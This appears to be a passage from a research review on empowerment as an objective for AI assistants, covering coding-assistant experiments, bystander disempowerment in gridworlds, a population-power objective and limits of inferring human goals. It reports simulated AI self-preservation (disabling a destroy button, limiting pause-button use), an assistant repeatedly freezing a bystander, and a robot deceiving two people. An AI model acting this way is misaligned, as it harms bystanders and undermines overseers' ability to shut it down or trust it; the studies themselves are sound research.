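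The hovering copilot is harder to interpret. One commenter on the essay sees it as proof that empowerment isn't safe to maximise. Cannell answers that c was set wrong and the game was too short. On a mission lasting years with limited fuel, a pilot would need to land safely to keep any options at all. That may be true, but the player in this game wanted to land now. A longer horizon helps only if the person's goal leaves them with more options later, and someone might want to land on a planet and stay there.

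Learning short-term preferences would fix many of these cases, but it brings back the inference that empowerment was supposed to replace. The experiments support using empowerment more selectively. Increasing the person's control worked well when their main problem was blocks or an unstable spacecraft and the assistant couldn't identify their goal, but goal inference was faster when the goal was clear. Du and colleagues suggest combining the two. In their gridworld, an assistant that had covered the real goal with a block could have recovered by switching to empowerment.

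### People who want fewer options

Some goals consist of giving up options. The same commenter mentions an environmentalist who volunteers to be tied to a tree and a tourist who takes a submarine deep into the ocean. Myers and colleagues give the example of a couple who have a child and can then travel to fewer places on holiday. They say an assistant shouldn't hinder such a choice, but nothing in their objective prevents it from doing so.

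Cannell replies that many such choices exchange one kind of control for another. The submarine trip costs money but gives the tourist knowledge and a good story, which may improve their social life. An assistant would have to include those benefits in its measure of control, which none of the experiments described here did. The reply also works less well for the protester, who accepts the ropes because being unable to leave makes the protest effective.

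A commenter suggests that the assistant could increase a person's options until they commit to a plan and then help with the plan, but thinks this would probably run into many other problems. The assistant would have to recognise when someone had really committed and work out what they had committed to, which again requires inferring their goals.

Another commenter, JenniferRM, asks what such an AI would do if someone decided to die after centuries of a full life. Cannell accepts that an AI devoted only to that person's empowerment would oppose that decision, and argues that an AI with ideal values would prevent suicide too. Another participant disagrees, pointing out that euthanasia is legal in several countries. JenniferRM instead proposes that an AI should never act on people without their permission. Unlike maximising control, this rule would protect a person's decision to give control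 up.

### Control that a person can't use

A person may also have control in theory that is useless in practice. In Cannell's extreme example, some sequence of keystrokes would give you access to billions of dollars in cryptocurrency, but you have no way of finding it. A simple calculation of capacity would still count the money as already within your reach. Cannell proposes counting only actions that a person could realistically work out. Effective empowerment partly does this, since it is calculated only from what the person does.

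One commenter describes a box that encrypts a person's actions and uses the result to decide the fate of the universe. Every action would have a different, enormous effect, but the person couldn't choose a good outcome.

*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) proves that a person's empowerment is always at least as large as the amount that their behaviour and its results reveal about their goal. But high empowerment doesn't guarantee that the goal shows in the results, and a goal that shows clearly may still go unmet.

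Suppose Alice wants to light one of four rooms. One control panel has a button for each room, which gives her 2 bits of control. Another has ten switches that change the pattern of lights on a distant wall, which gives her 10 bits. An assistant that maximised her empowerment would give her the second panel, even though it can't light any of the rooms.

Suppose someone rewires the first panel so that every button lights the wrong room. An observer can still tell from the lit room which button Alice pressed, and therefore which room she wanted. The panel still carries 2 bits about her goal, but she never gets the right light. In practice, she would soon learn the new wiring. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues treat her way of pursuing each goal as fixed, while Myers and colleagues assume that she adapts to the assistant. That assumption allows their theorem to connect information about a goal with success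 at achieving it.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues compare empowerment with a measure that asks directly whether people can get what they want. For each goal g on a list, C(g) is the probability that the person would achieve it if they tried. The person's power is

log₂ Σ C(g)^ζ

The exponent ζ is normally greater than 1, which favours reliable success. With ζ = 2, someone who can certainly achieve any of four goals scores log₂ 4 = 2, while someone with a 50% chance of achieving each scores log₂(4 × 0.5²) = 0. The ten-switch panel adds nothing to this score unless some of the goals involve the wall.

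Ruiz-Serra and colleagues found that empowerment and this kind of measure were correlated in simulations of random environments, but agreed on the best state only about half the time. The alternative to empowerment needs much more information, because it requires a list of possible goals and a model of how the person would pursue each one. They don't claim that any of the measures they compare is a safe objective by itself.

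### Whose control the agent increases

Klyubin and colleagues designed empowerment as a drive for an agent's own behaviour, and many researchers still use it that way. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, describes agents that earn reward for control over their own future states. Such an agent might settle in a small area from which it can reach many different states. A robot that maximises its own empowerment can therefore behave very differently from one that helps a person.

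Salge and Polani simulated a robot with a safety system that switches it off whenever it comes close to a person. A robot that maximised its own empowerment would keep away from people, because its empowerment falls to zero near them. Salge and Polani also describe a computer-controlled companion in a dungeon game that avoided the player's line of fire because the player could have shot it. Its designers solved this by having it assume that the player would never shoot it.

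A robot's self-preservation can still be useful to its owner, since a broken robot can't help. Salge and Polani suggest that a robot that plans far enough ahead would look after itself because its owner will need it later. This makes it hard to tell from a robot's behavior whether it aims to increase its owner's control or its own. Cannell expects an AI that serves people and one that serves itself to start in much the same way, by gathering knowledge and resources, and thinks this makes it harder to judge an AI by what it does.

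The two objectives conflict when a person and a robot can both affect the same thing. In Salge and Polani's simulation, the robot began to lose control over its own position in the same area where the person gained it. Salge and Polani therefore prefer to reward a robot for how much the person can influence it, because rewarding the robot for its influence over the person could encourage it to take control away from them. Two people can compete for control in the same way, and *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) examines how an assistant that empowers its user can reduce a bystander's control.

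## What happens to users and bystanders when assistants maximise a user's control?

A coding assistant can take control away from the programmer it serves by writing too much. It suggests a long block of code, and the programmer accepts it because most of it looks right, then has to find and undo the one part that rests on a wrong assumption. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* presents a method called Empower, which trains a language model to write the obvious part and stop before the next real decision. Like the assistants in the previous section, it does not try to infer the person's goal.

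### Writing only what is predictable

Ellis and colleagues, who developed Empower, start with finished programs. They cut each program at a random point and use a language model to estimate how likely the text after the cut was, given the text before it. Language models work in *tokens*, which are words or parts of words. The assistant learns to write the longest run of tokens that satisfies

−log₂ P(next i tokens | text so far) < η

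Here η is a threshold that the designer chooses. The rule is the same as requiring the whole run to have a probability above 2^(−η).

Suppose a programmer starts a Python loop by typing "for i in", then types "range(n):" and the body of the loop.

| Next piece of text | Its probability | Probability of the whole run |
|---|---|---|
| range | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| ( | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| n | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| ): | 0.90 | 0.47 |
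| First word of the loop's body | 0.10 | 0.05 |

With η = 0.32, the probability threshold is 0.80, so the assistant learns to write "range(" and leave the programmer to decide how many times the loop runs. With η = 4, the threshold falls to about 0.06, so the assistant learns to finish the line and stop before the loop body.

The model that estimates these probabilities has the code but not the problem the program is meant to solve. Steps that depend on the problem therefore tend to look uncertain, and those are the steps a programmer would usually want to choose.

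The rule is connected to effective empowerment by an inequality. The information that the next token carries about later text can't exceed the uncertainty about the token itself:

I(next token; later text | text so far) ≤ H(next token | text so far)

If the next token is easy to predict, its entropy H is small, so the programmer would gain almost no influence by typing it and loses little if the assistant does. Showing that the assistant may safely write the token requires an upper bound on this influence, because even with a lower bound near zero, the token could be an important decision.

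The bound is less informative about tokens that are hard to predict. A programmer might give a variable any of a dozen names, and the assistant will stop at the name even though the choice hardly affects what the program does. The programmer then has to do some extra typing, which is usually better than having the assistant make a decision for them.

The assistant can still take decisions away from programmers, because Empower estimates the entropy from the one token the programmer wrote. Suppose nine programmers in ten sort a list in ascending order and the tenth sorts it in descending order. The entropy of that choice is 0.47 bits, but if the recorded programmer made the common choice, the estimate is 0.15 bits, which is below even the stricter threshold. The assistant then learns to write the common choice, and the tenth programmer has to correct it.

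### Results with simulated programmers

Ellis and colleagues first tested Empower on 554 competition problems from LiveCodeBench, with a larger language model acting as the programmer. In each round, this model accepted or rejected the assistant's suggestion, then wrote up to ten tokens of its own. A problem counted as solved only if the finished program passed every test. They compared Empower with untrained assistants, with or without a cap on suggestion length, and with assistants trained to write a fixed or random number of tokens.

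| Assistant | Simulated programmer | Solved with Empower | Solved with the best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 27B | 17.6% | 7.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | Gemma 3 27B | 17.8% | 10.1% |
| Qwen3 14B | Gemma 3 27B | 17.0% | 10.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.3 70B | 28.2% | 17.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | Llama 3.3 70B | 21.8% | 19.8% |
| Qwen3 14B | Llama 3.3 70B | 24.9% | 17.4% |

Empower came first in all six pairings, although its lead in the fifth was about the size of the standard error. The paper's abstract reports an average gain of 192%, but that figure seems to come from comparing Empower with one of the weaker alternatives in a single pairing. Its gains over the best alternative in each pairing range from 10% to 151%. The comparison didn't include a simulated programmer working alone, so the results don't show how much any of these assistants helped.

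The programs that the assistants learned from were also written by a model. Gemma wrote one attempt at each of 4,138 competition problems, and Ellis and colleagues kept the attempts whether or not they were correct. They generated a separate set with Llama 3.3 70B for the tests in which it simulated the programmer. Each assistant therefore learned from text by the same model it later assisted, so that text matched the simulated programmer's writing more closely than it would match a real programmer's.

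Acceptance rate was a poor measure of usefulness in these tests. When Llama 3.3 70B played the programmer, it accepted 54 to 60% of suggestions from untrained assistants that could write at most ten tokens, and 32 to 49% of Empower's. But it solved fewer problems with the short suggestions than with Empower's. Ellis and colleagues therefore also calculated a score that counts only correct programs and subtracts a little for each token the programmer has to read or write. Empower had the highest score in every pairing.

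### What 18 programmers preferred

Ellis and colleagues then ran a double-blind study with 18 people. Each person worked on one of two Python problems, one of which was to simulate a player walking around a grid with lava squares. They spent 25 minutes on it alone, then 15 minutes on the same problem with each of two assistants, in random order. One assistant was Llama 3.1 8B trained with Empower, and the other was the same model without that training and with a cap of 20 tokens per suggestion.

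| Measure | Empower | Untrained assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Share of people who would most enjoy using it | 78% | 22% |
| Share who found its suggestions more relevant | 61% | 39% |
| Suggestions per person | 208 | 333 |
| Average length of a suggestion, in characters | 43.6 | 82.2 |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Characters later deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

Fourteen of the 18 people preferred Empower (p = 0.015). The differences in acceptance and deletion were statistically significant, but the difference in relevance was not (p = 0.24). People seem to have liked Empower mainly because it interrupted them less and left them less to undo. They accepted fewer than one in ten suggestions from either assistant, but the untrained one made so many more that they accepted more of its suggestions in total (about 21 per person, compared with 17 for Empower).

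The study didn't measure whether people finished sooner or wrote better programs. Participants had also spent 25 minutes on the problem before meeting an assistant, so they probably knew what they wanted to type, which suits an assistant that finishes lines. Because the study compared the assistant with an untrained model, it can't separate the effect of the empowerment rule from the effect of making fewer and shorter suggestions.

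Empower needs no ratings from people during training, but the study's design did depend on them. Ellis and colleagues ran a pilot in which people tried several assistants, and took the favourites into the main study. The favourite version of Empower had η = 4, while the simulated tests used 0.32. The assistant in the simulated tests stops once its text is less than 80% likely to be right, while the one people preferred continues until that probability falls to about 6%. The objective doesn't determine how much an assistant should write, so someone has to set that by finding out what people like, much as Du and colleagues had to tune the bonus that made their copilot hover.

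### What a bystander loses

Many assistants will act in places that other people use too, unlike the file of a programmer working alone. For example, if a manager's assistant keeps reserving the best meeting rooms, the manager gains flexibility and the rest of the team loses it. Those team members are *bystanders*, people the assistant affects but doesn't serve.

*When Assisting One Disempowers Another* defines the loss by comparing two assistants in the same environment. One is the trained assistant, and the other is a reference. For each, add up the bystander's effective empowerment (the information that their actions carry about what happens next) over a whole episode, with later steps counting for slightly less. Call the totals J(trained) and J(reference). The bystander's disempowerment is

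D = J(reference) − J(trained)

If D is positive, the trained assistant disempowers the bystander.

Effective empowerment can detect harm that relative reachability would miss. If a lift stops at every floor in turn whichever button a visitor presses, the visitor can still reach every floor, so relative reachability registers no loss. But the buttons no longer make any difference, so the visitor's effective empowerment in the lift is zero.

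The paper also proves a theorem about when disempowerment occurs. An action is a trade-off if it increases the user's long-run control and reduces the bystander's, compared with what the reference assistant would do. If the trained assistant makes trade-offs more often than the reference, and the total loss from these extra trade-offs exceeds what the bystander gains in other ways, the bystander ends up with less control. For example, if ten extra trade-offs each reduce the bystander's control by 0.3 bits, the total loss is 3 bits. If the assistant's other actions restore at most 2 bits, the bystander loses at least 1 bit overall. The theorem does little more than add up gains and losses, and it doesn't predict how often a real assistant will make trade-offs. But it shows that the outcome depends on what the assistant chooses as well as on what the environment allows.

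### Four hundred small maps

Yang, Cakmak and colleagues measured disempowerment in a set of gridworlds called Disempower-Grid. They generated 400 random five-by-five maps with walls, movable boxes, a user, a bystander and an assistant. The user and the bystander each take the shortest route to a goal square, and when they arrive, a new goal appears elsewhere. For each map, the researchers trained one assistant to maximise the user's effective empowerment and another to get the user to the goal. They call the second objective goal inference, but according to the paper's appendix, the assistant observes the user's goal, so wrong guesses about the goal can't explain its results.

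The maps came in four groups of 100, which differed in what the assistant could do. The table shows how often each assistant disempowered the bystander.

| What the assistant can do | Maximises the user's control | Pursues the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box on the map | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box, and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

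The two objectives gave similar results when the assistant had to stand beside a box to move it. The differences were statistically significant when the assistant had the greater abilities in the last two rows.

The largest gap appeared when the assistant could freeze the bystander. An assistant that pursues the user's goal gets more reward when the user arrives sooner, and a bystander can get in the way. Its reward includes no penalty for freezing people, so even a small gain in speed is enough reason to do it. In one map, the assistant froze the bystander whenever the bystander tried to move while the user was nearby.

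The researchers suggest that the other assistant had less reason to freeze anyone because of how it estimated the user's control. It simulates three steps in which everyone else moves at random, and measures how well the user's first move predicts where the user ends up. This calculation already includes the bystander's unpredictability, so the assistant doesn't treat the bystander as an obstacle to a plan. The researchers didn't test this explanation. If it is right, the figure of 27% may be low partly because the assistant's model of the bystander is crude. With a better model, the assistant could predict that the bystander was about to block the user's path, which could give it a reason to freeze the bystander.

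Maximising the user's control also caused harms. In one map, an assistant that could push boxes but not pull them stopped on the bystander's goal and stayed there for the rest of the episode. It didn't know where either person's goal was, so it had no reason to move. The assistant that pursued the user's goal didn't do this. In another map, the bystander started in a corner behind a box, and assistants that could have removed the box left it there. The bystander's loss was more severe when the assistant pursued the user's goal, because the user never needed to enter that corner, while an assistant that maximised the user's control had some reason to open it up.

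### How much depends on the reference?

Leaving a box where it was counts as disempowerment because the reference assistant acts at random, and would sometimes have moved the box by accident. A different reference would give different answers. In the following illustration, the figures are a bystander's average control in bits per step:

| Bystander's situation | No assistant | Random assistant | Trained assistant |
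|---|---|---|---|
| Starts in the open | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| Starts trapped behind a box | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |

Compared with the random assistant, the trained one leaves the first bystander better off and disempowers the second. Compared with no assistant, it disempowers the first and has no effect on the second. Both comparisons are reasonable, but a bystander who never agreed to have an assistant around would probably care more about the comparison with no assistant.

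The random assistant has the same abilities as the trained one, so in the last group of maps it sometimes freezes the bystander too. This makes it an easier baseline to beat. The 96% is more striking as a result, because the assistant that pursued the user's goal nearly always left the bystander with less control than random freezing did. The easier baseline also makes the 27% less reassuring, since an assistant could do better than random freezing and still leave the bystander worse off than if it had never been there.

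The rows of the table are hard to compare with each other because both the maps and the reference change between them. Comparisons within a row are safer, but the definition still counts any loss, however small. If the researchers applied it in the same way to each map, an assistant that made no systematic difference would still appear to disempower the bystander about half the time by chance. Rates between 43% and 61% are therefore difficult to interpret without knowing how large the losses were, while 96% is clearly a harmful pattern. Rates of 27% and 31% suggest that clearing space for the user often left the bystander no worse off than random behaviour did.

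The starting positions also affect the rates. The program that generated the maps first boxed the user in, then placed the remaining boxes away from the bystander's path, so the user had a lot to gain from the assistant and the bystander often had something to lose. We can't use these rates to estimate how often an assistant in an ordinary office would disempower someone.

### Counting the bystander too

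One possible remedy is to have the assistant maximise the sum of the two people's control. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues tried this on 110 other maps, in which each person had to pick up a key before entering the goal. An assistant that maximised only the user's control disempowered the bystander in 106 of them (96%), so the rate depends heavily on the kind of map. Maximising the sum increased the bystander's control in 52% of those 106 maps and made no significant difference in the rest.

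When the assistant gave both people equal weight, the user reached significantly fewer goals across the 106 maps than with an assistant devoted to the user alone, and the bystander reached significantly more. In the one map that the researchers show in detail, both people still did better than with a random assistant. Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on whose interests the assistant should serve, and the researchers say their method doesn't determine what the weights should be. They also point out that the assistant must know what actions each bystander could take, which may be unrealistic in a crowd.

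Another weakness of adding up control is that it can favour taking everything from one person to give another more. Suppose two people have 2 bits each, for a total of 4. If the assistant could give one of them 4.5 bits by leaving the other with none, the joint objective would favour doing so because the total would rise to 4.5.

### Measuring the power of a whole population

Heitzig and Potham designed an objective that rules out trades like this one. They first set it out in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) and derived a revised version from explicit principles in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026). The objective replaces empowerment with the goal-based measure of power from the previous section, log₂ Σ C(g)^ζ. The robot never forms a belief about which of the possible goals the person has.

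In the revised version, C(g) is 1 if the goal is already met and falls slightly with each step of delay. With a discount of 1% per step, a goal that Alice is certain to reach in ten steps scores 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90. The robot's model of how Alice would pursue each goal includes her habits, her mistakes and what she expects other people to do, so an option that she can't find or understand barely adds to her power.

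If Iₕ is the power of person h in bits, the power of the whole population at one moment is

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξ·Iₕ)

The sum includes a penalty for each person, which shrinks as that person's power grows. The number ξ determines how much priority the formula gives to the people with the least power. With ξ = 1, the penalty is 1 for someone with no power, 1/2 for someone with 1 bit, and 1/4 for someone with 2 bits.

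| Power of two people, in bits | Simple sum | P with ξ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and 2 | 4 | 1.00 |
| 3 and 1 | 4 | 0.68 |
| 4.5 and 0 | 4.5 | −0.06 |

The simple sum is highest in the last row, where one person has nothing, while P is highest when both have 2 bits.

The formula gives special protection to a person's last choice between two options. With ξ = 1, taking away someone's only bit raises the penalty from 1/2 to 1. Giving unlimited power to another person who starts with 1 bit reduces the penalty by at most 1/2, so one such person's gain can never outweigh the loss, but large gains for two can. To protect one person's last bit against gains for k such people, the designer must choose ξ so that k ≤ 2^ξ − 1, which requires a ξ of about 10 for a thousand people and about 33 for eight billion. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that this much inequality aversion may look extreme, and defend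 it by comparing it to minimal individual rights.

The formula behaves oddly if the size of the population can change. P is 2 for one person with 2 bits, but only 1 for two people with 2 bits each. Taken literally, the formula would give a robot that could influence how many people are born a reason to prefer fewer births. Heitzig and Potham list population ethics among the problems they leave open.

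They combine different moments in much the same way:

L = −log₂ E[ (Σ γᵗ·2^(−η·Pₜ))^ρ ]

Pₜ is the population's power t steps from now, γ makes later steps count for less, and E is the average over possible futures. (This η is unrelated to Empower's threshold.) A positive η makes the robot avoid periods of very low power, even if accepting them would bring high power at other times. A smaller total is better, and with η = 1 and no discounting, two steps at P = 2 add up to 0.5, while one step at 4 and one at 0 add up to 1.06. The last parameter, ρ, makes the robot averse to uncertainty about the future.

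Like the Boltzmann-rational person in the first section, the robot is then more likely to choose actions that lead to higher L, but doesn't always choose them. Heitzig and Potham prefer this to full maximisation because their measure almost certainly leaves out some important aspects of power, and a robot that maximised it might ruin those aspects.

### What such a robot would do

Heitzig and Potham worked out the robot's behaviour in several very small models. One concerns how many options it should offer. A robot that maximised empowerment would offer as many as possible. Theirs accounts for the fact that people make more mistakes with longer menus, and would offer about

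k ≈ (e^β − 1) / (ζ − 1)

where β is the person's reliability. With ζ = 2, this gives about 2 options if β is 1 and about 19 if β is 3. However, someone with β = 3 would pick the option they wanted from a menu of 19 only 53% of the time. The formula accepts this because it values the extra goals within reach, but many people would prefer a shorter menu.

The robot would also sometimes ask for confirmation. Suppose Alice gives the wrong answer one time in ten, and each step of delay reduces the value of the result by 1%. If the robot obeys her first command, her chance of getting what she wants (adjusted for delay) is 0.89. If it first asks her to confirm, this rises to 0.96. A second request would lower it slightly, so the robot asks once and then obeys. It would also announce in advance what each of its buttons does, since Alice can use a button well only if she can predict the result.

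The robot would normally divide a resource such as money equally between two people if each extra unit adds no more power than the one before. If each extra unit adds more power than the one before, the robot may divide the resource unequally. In one example, power equals the square of a person's share, and the robot gives everything to one person despite its aversion to inequality.

Worryingly, in a model with a pause button and a destroy button, the robot usually disables the destroy button because it could not help once destroyed. It leaves the pause button working only if it expects people to use it rarely. When the robot's help raises a person's power from 90 to 100 on the model's scale, the limit is about one press for every eleven opportunities. A robot using Jeon and colleagues' recipe would treat a press of the off switch as evidence that it was about to do something unwanted. This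 robot has no beliefs about what people want, so it cannot learn from a press whether its help is welcome. Heitzig and Potham suggest that designers could have the robot assume it might break down or turn harmful, which would discourage it from making people dependent on it.

The robot may also deceive people. In another example, two people can each cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each succeeds three-quarters of the time, but each does better by doing the opposite of what they expect the other to do. The robot gets its best result by falsely convincing each that the other will defect. Both then cooperate, and their combined power is higher than if they had predicted each other correctly. Heitzig and Potham say it isn't clear whether this deception is undesirable, since it happens only when it increases people's power by the paper's measure. For designers who want to discourage it,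 they suggest a penalty on the gap between what people believe about each other and what the robot predicts.

Very little of this has experimental support. The 2025 paper includes one experiment, in a gridworld with one robot and one person behind a locked door. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, open the door and move out of the way, without any information about where the person wanted to go. This shows that the measure of individual power can produce useful help in a simple case. But with only one person, the experiment could not test how the objective shares power between people. The 2026 paper contains proofs and worked examples but no experiments, and leaves testing to a later paper.

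Heitzig and Potham also describe a more limited use of their measure as a constraint on an assistant that serves one person. The assistant could pursue its user's goal directly, but only through actions that it expects to leave humanity's long-term power at least as high as if the present level continued. This rule might have stopped the assistant in Disempower-Grid from repeatedly freezing the bystander. It would not protect every bystander, because it limits only the loss of humanity's total power, and gains for others could outweigh a small or brief loss for one person.

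## Which questions about a person's goals can no amount of this evidence settle?

An assistant that only increases people's control doesn't need to know what they want. A robot that tries to find out will start with many doubts, and it can remove some of them by watching for longer. If Alice keeps passing her vase without breaking it, the robot can eventually become almost certain that she is careful, but other questions stay open however long it watches.

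Suppose Alice's study is always a mess, and a robot has to work out whether she likes it that way or is too busy to tidy, starting from even odds. On a working day, the study is messy with probability 0.99 under either explanation, so a photograph of the mess multiplies the odds by 0.99/0.99 = 1. Then Alice has a free afternoon at home. The probability that the study is still messy afterwards is 0.99 if she likes the mess but, say, 0.33 if she was only too busy, because she would then probably tidy it.

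| Evidence | Probability if she likes mess | Probability if she is too busy | Odds that she likes mess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messy in 1 photograph | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1 to 1 |
| Messy in 100 photographs | 0.37 | 0.37 | 1 to 1 |
| Still messy after 1 free afternoon | 0.99 | 0.33 | 3 to 1 |
| Still messy after 3 free afternoons | 0.97 | 0.04 | 27 to 1 |
| Tidy after 1 free afternoon | 0.01 | 0.67 | 1 to 67 |

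The free afternoon helps because the two explanations predict different outcomes for it. But the calculation assumes that Alice does what she wants when she has time. If she hates the mess but always puts off tidying, the study will stay messy through every free afternoon, and the robot will become increasingly confident of the wrong answer.

### Any goal fits any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a general version of this problem. Their observer already knows what a person would do in every possible situation, so further observation would teach it nothing. They model the person as a reward function R and a *planner* p, which turns a reward function into behaviour and contains all the person's skills, biases and mistakes. The observer knows only the resulting behaviour, p(R), and has to infer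 both R and p from it.

For any behaviour and any goal, some planner connects the two. The proof takes one line, because a planner can ignore the goal and produce that behaviour anyway. Suppose Alice always walks around her vase:

| What she wants | How she decides |
|---|---|
| An intact vase | She picks the best action for her goal |
| A broken vase | She picks the worst action for her goal |
| Nothing | She walks around vases whatever her goal is |
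| To make exactly the moves she makes | She picks the best action for her goal |

All four rows are equally good at predicting everything Alice will ever do. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a theorem by Everitt and colleagues to the case where the robot has no other information. It implies that whatever the robot does, some goal that fits Alice's behaviour would make the robot's regret at least half the largest possible.

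### Why simplicity doesn't help

The last three rows look contrived, and the usual response to contrived explanations is to prefer the simplest one that fits. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the pair. Their argument goes like this:

1. Any pair that fits can generate Alice's behaviour, since a program only has to run the planner on the goal. Describing her behaviour therefore takes hardly any more code than describing the simplest pair.
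2. A few more lines turn a description of her behaviour into a useless pair, such as "she wants nothing and does this anyway".
3. The useless pairs are therefore about as short as any pair can be.
4. Reversing the sign of both the goal and the planner takes only a few symbols, so a goal and its opposite are about equally simple.

A standard way to favour short programs is to halve the starting probability for each extra bit. If the sensible account of Alice is 20 bits longer than a useless one, it starts out about a million times less probable. No observation can reduce that gap, because both accounts make the same predictions.

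Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, but don't prove, that the sensible account is longer, partly because it has to state how strong each bias is. For example, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers can affect how much they will pay for something, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about which choices are rational, so a full record of behaviour doesn't determine the account. The fourth step doesn't need this conjecture and is damaging enough by itself, since a robot that can't distinguish a goal from its opposite can't safely act on either. The argument assumes a reasonable programming language, because somebody could invent one in which the sensible account is the shortest to write.

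### What modest assumptions can do

People judge each other's wishes all the time and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share some assumptions not learned from observation, which they call *normative assumptions*. They hope that a few of these, with enough data, would be sufficient to infer what a person wants.

Reward Learning by Simulating the Past makes such assumptions. It treats Alice as Boltzmann-rational, which excludes a person who acts against her own goal. That assumption also excludes a person who wants nothing, since she would wander at random. Limiting the reward to features such as the number of broken vases excludes a wish to make particular moves for their own sake. Only the first row of the table is left, and the method gets a sensible answer because its designers ruled out the other rows in advance.

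Knowing how someone reaches a decision could also help. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice has a very strong poker hand, but Bob's confident play suggests that his may be stronger. She calls his bet. She may want the money and trust the odds, which favour her. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and trust her impression that he has the better hand. These goals are opposites here, but either would explain the call. If Alice were a program, her code could settle the question, provided that a variable labelled as the chance of winning really represented that, but human brains have no such labels.

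In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) trained a network on behaviour from 1,280 simulated robot tasks with known rewards, then used it to infer the reward behind new behaviour. In one test, the demonstrator reached towards the place where an object should go but never picked anything up. A robot trained on the inferred reward scored 0.82 for how close it brought the object to its goal, compared with 0.90 for one trained on the true reward. Imitation methods scored zero or less. The network also handled consistent errors better than random ones, because it could learn to reverse them.

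However, the method works only if new people behave like those in the examples, and somebody has to supply the true rewards. In Alice's home, supplying them would mean already knowing what many similar people want.

### What unlimited data would leave open

In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out what would still be uncertain even if the robot's model of Alice were exactly right. A reward is only *partially identifiable* if even unlimited data could not distinguish between several versions of it. The table gives some of their results for a single environment.

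| Data | Changes to the reward that it can't detect |
|---|---|
| Choices of someone who always acts optimally | Any change that leaves the same actions optimal |
| Choices of a Boltzmann-rational person | Potential-based shaping, and moving reward between the possible results of an action without changing its average |
| Noisy comparisons of complete histories | Adding the same amount to every history |
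| Noisy comparisons of fragments of any length | None |
| Error-free comparisons of fragments | Rescaling, and in some environments any change that preserves the order of the rewards and which of them are zero |

None of these sources gives any information about events that can't happen. Noisy comparisons reveal more than error-free ones, which show only which of two options is better. If people choose according to the Boltzmann formula, the share who choose the better option also shows how much better it is.

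Anything calculated from a person's policy is at least as ambiguous about their goals as the policy itself. The probability of finding a room in a given state is calculated from the policy, so photographs of Alice's study can't settle any question about her goals that a complete record of her choices would leave open. They usually leave more questions open, as in the ring of rooms.

A method that reports a single reward may therefore be using a convention to select it. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) shows how an extra constraint can pick out one reward from the many that fit, but the others fit the data equally well.

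This ambiguity is often harmless if the robot stays in the same environment, because the same actions are best under every reward that fits the evidence. Error-free comparisons are an exception. If the robot learns that Alice prefers tea to coffee and coffee to water, it still doesn't know whether she would rather have coffee or a coin toss between tea and water.

### A change in the floor

The ambiguity becomes more serious when the robot uses the reward somewhere else. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a slippery grid. Someone who tries to step right lands on the square directly to the right or on one of the two squares diagonally to the right, each with probability 1/3. The following rewards illustrate the problem:

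| Landing square | Reward A | Reward B |
|---|---|---|
| Directly right | 1 | −1 |
| Diagonally right, either square | 1 | 2 |
| Average on the slippery floor | 1 | 1 |
| Result on a dry floor | 1 | −1 |

If the rewards for moving left mirror these, a person behaves the same way on the slippery floor under either reward, so no number of observations there can show which one the person has. On a dry floor, every step goes where the person intends, and the two rewards lead the person in opposite directions.

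Skalse and Abate prove that two rewards can fit the same behaviour in one environment and be as different as possible in another, however small the difference between the environments. This is a worst-case result, and when the floor changes only slightly, the rewards need huge values that almost cancel, which few people's preferences are likely to have. Requiring the reward to depend only on the current state and action rules out the pair in the table, but this helps only if the person's real preferences meet that requirement.

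Deliberate feedback has a similar weakness. Larian and colleagues compared two small maps with the same features but different layouts. Feedback from the first map identified a reward that worked on both. Even unlimited feedback from the second left the reward ambiguous in a way that could cause failures on the first.

### When the model of the person is slightly wrong

Real people are not exactly Boltzmann-rational, so the robot's model will always contain errors. Suppose it wrongly believes that a busy Alice would leave her study messy on 97% of working days instead of 99%. Each photograph of the mess multiplies the robot's odds that she likes it by 0.99/0.97. After a hundred photographs the odds are 7.7 to 1, and after two hundred they are 59 to 1. The photographs contain no information about her preference, so all of this confidence comes from the mistake, and it grows with more data.

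Skalse and Abate prove that if the robot needs to correctly rank every possible way of behaving, the Boltzmann model tolerates only errors in β, which only rescale the reward. If the robot needs only the best actions, the model works for anyone who chooses the best action more often than each alternative. It therefore works well when a person occasionally slips, but not when they habitually put things off.

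Errors about how much a person values the future can do much more harm. Suppose the robot assumes that Alice values a reward one step later at 0.9 of its present value. It considers adding 90 to her reward for entering the hall and subtracting 100 for going from there to the kitchen. Under its assumption these changes cancel (90 − 0.9 × 100 = 0), so the robot can't rule them out from her behaviour. If her real figure is 0.95, they add up to −5, which could reverse her choice between walking through the hall and going straight to the kitchen. Larger changes would cause larger errors. Skalse and Abate prove that even a tiny mistake in this figure, or in the model of how the world responds to actions, can lead to a reward almost unrelated to the true one.

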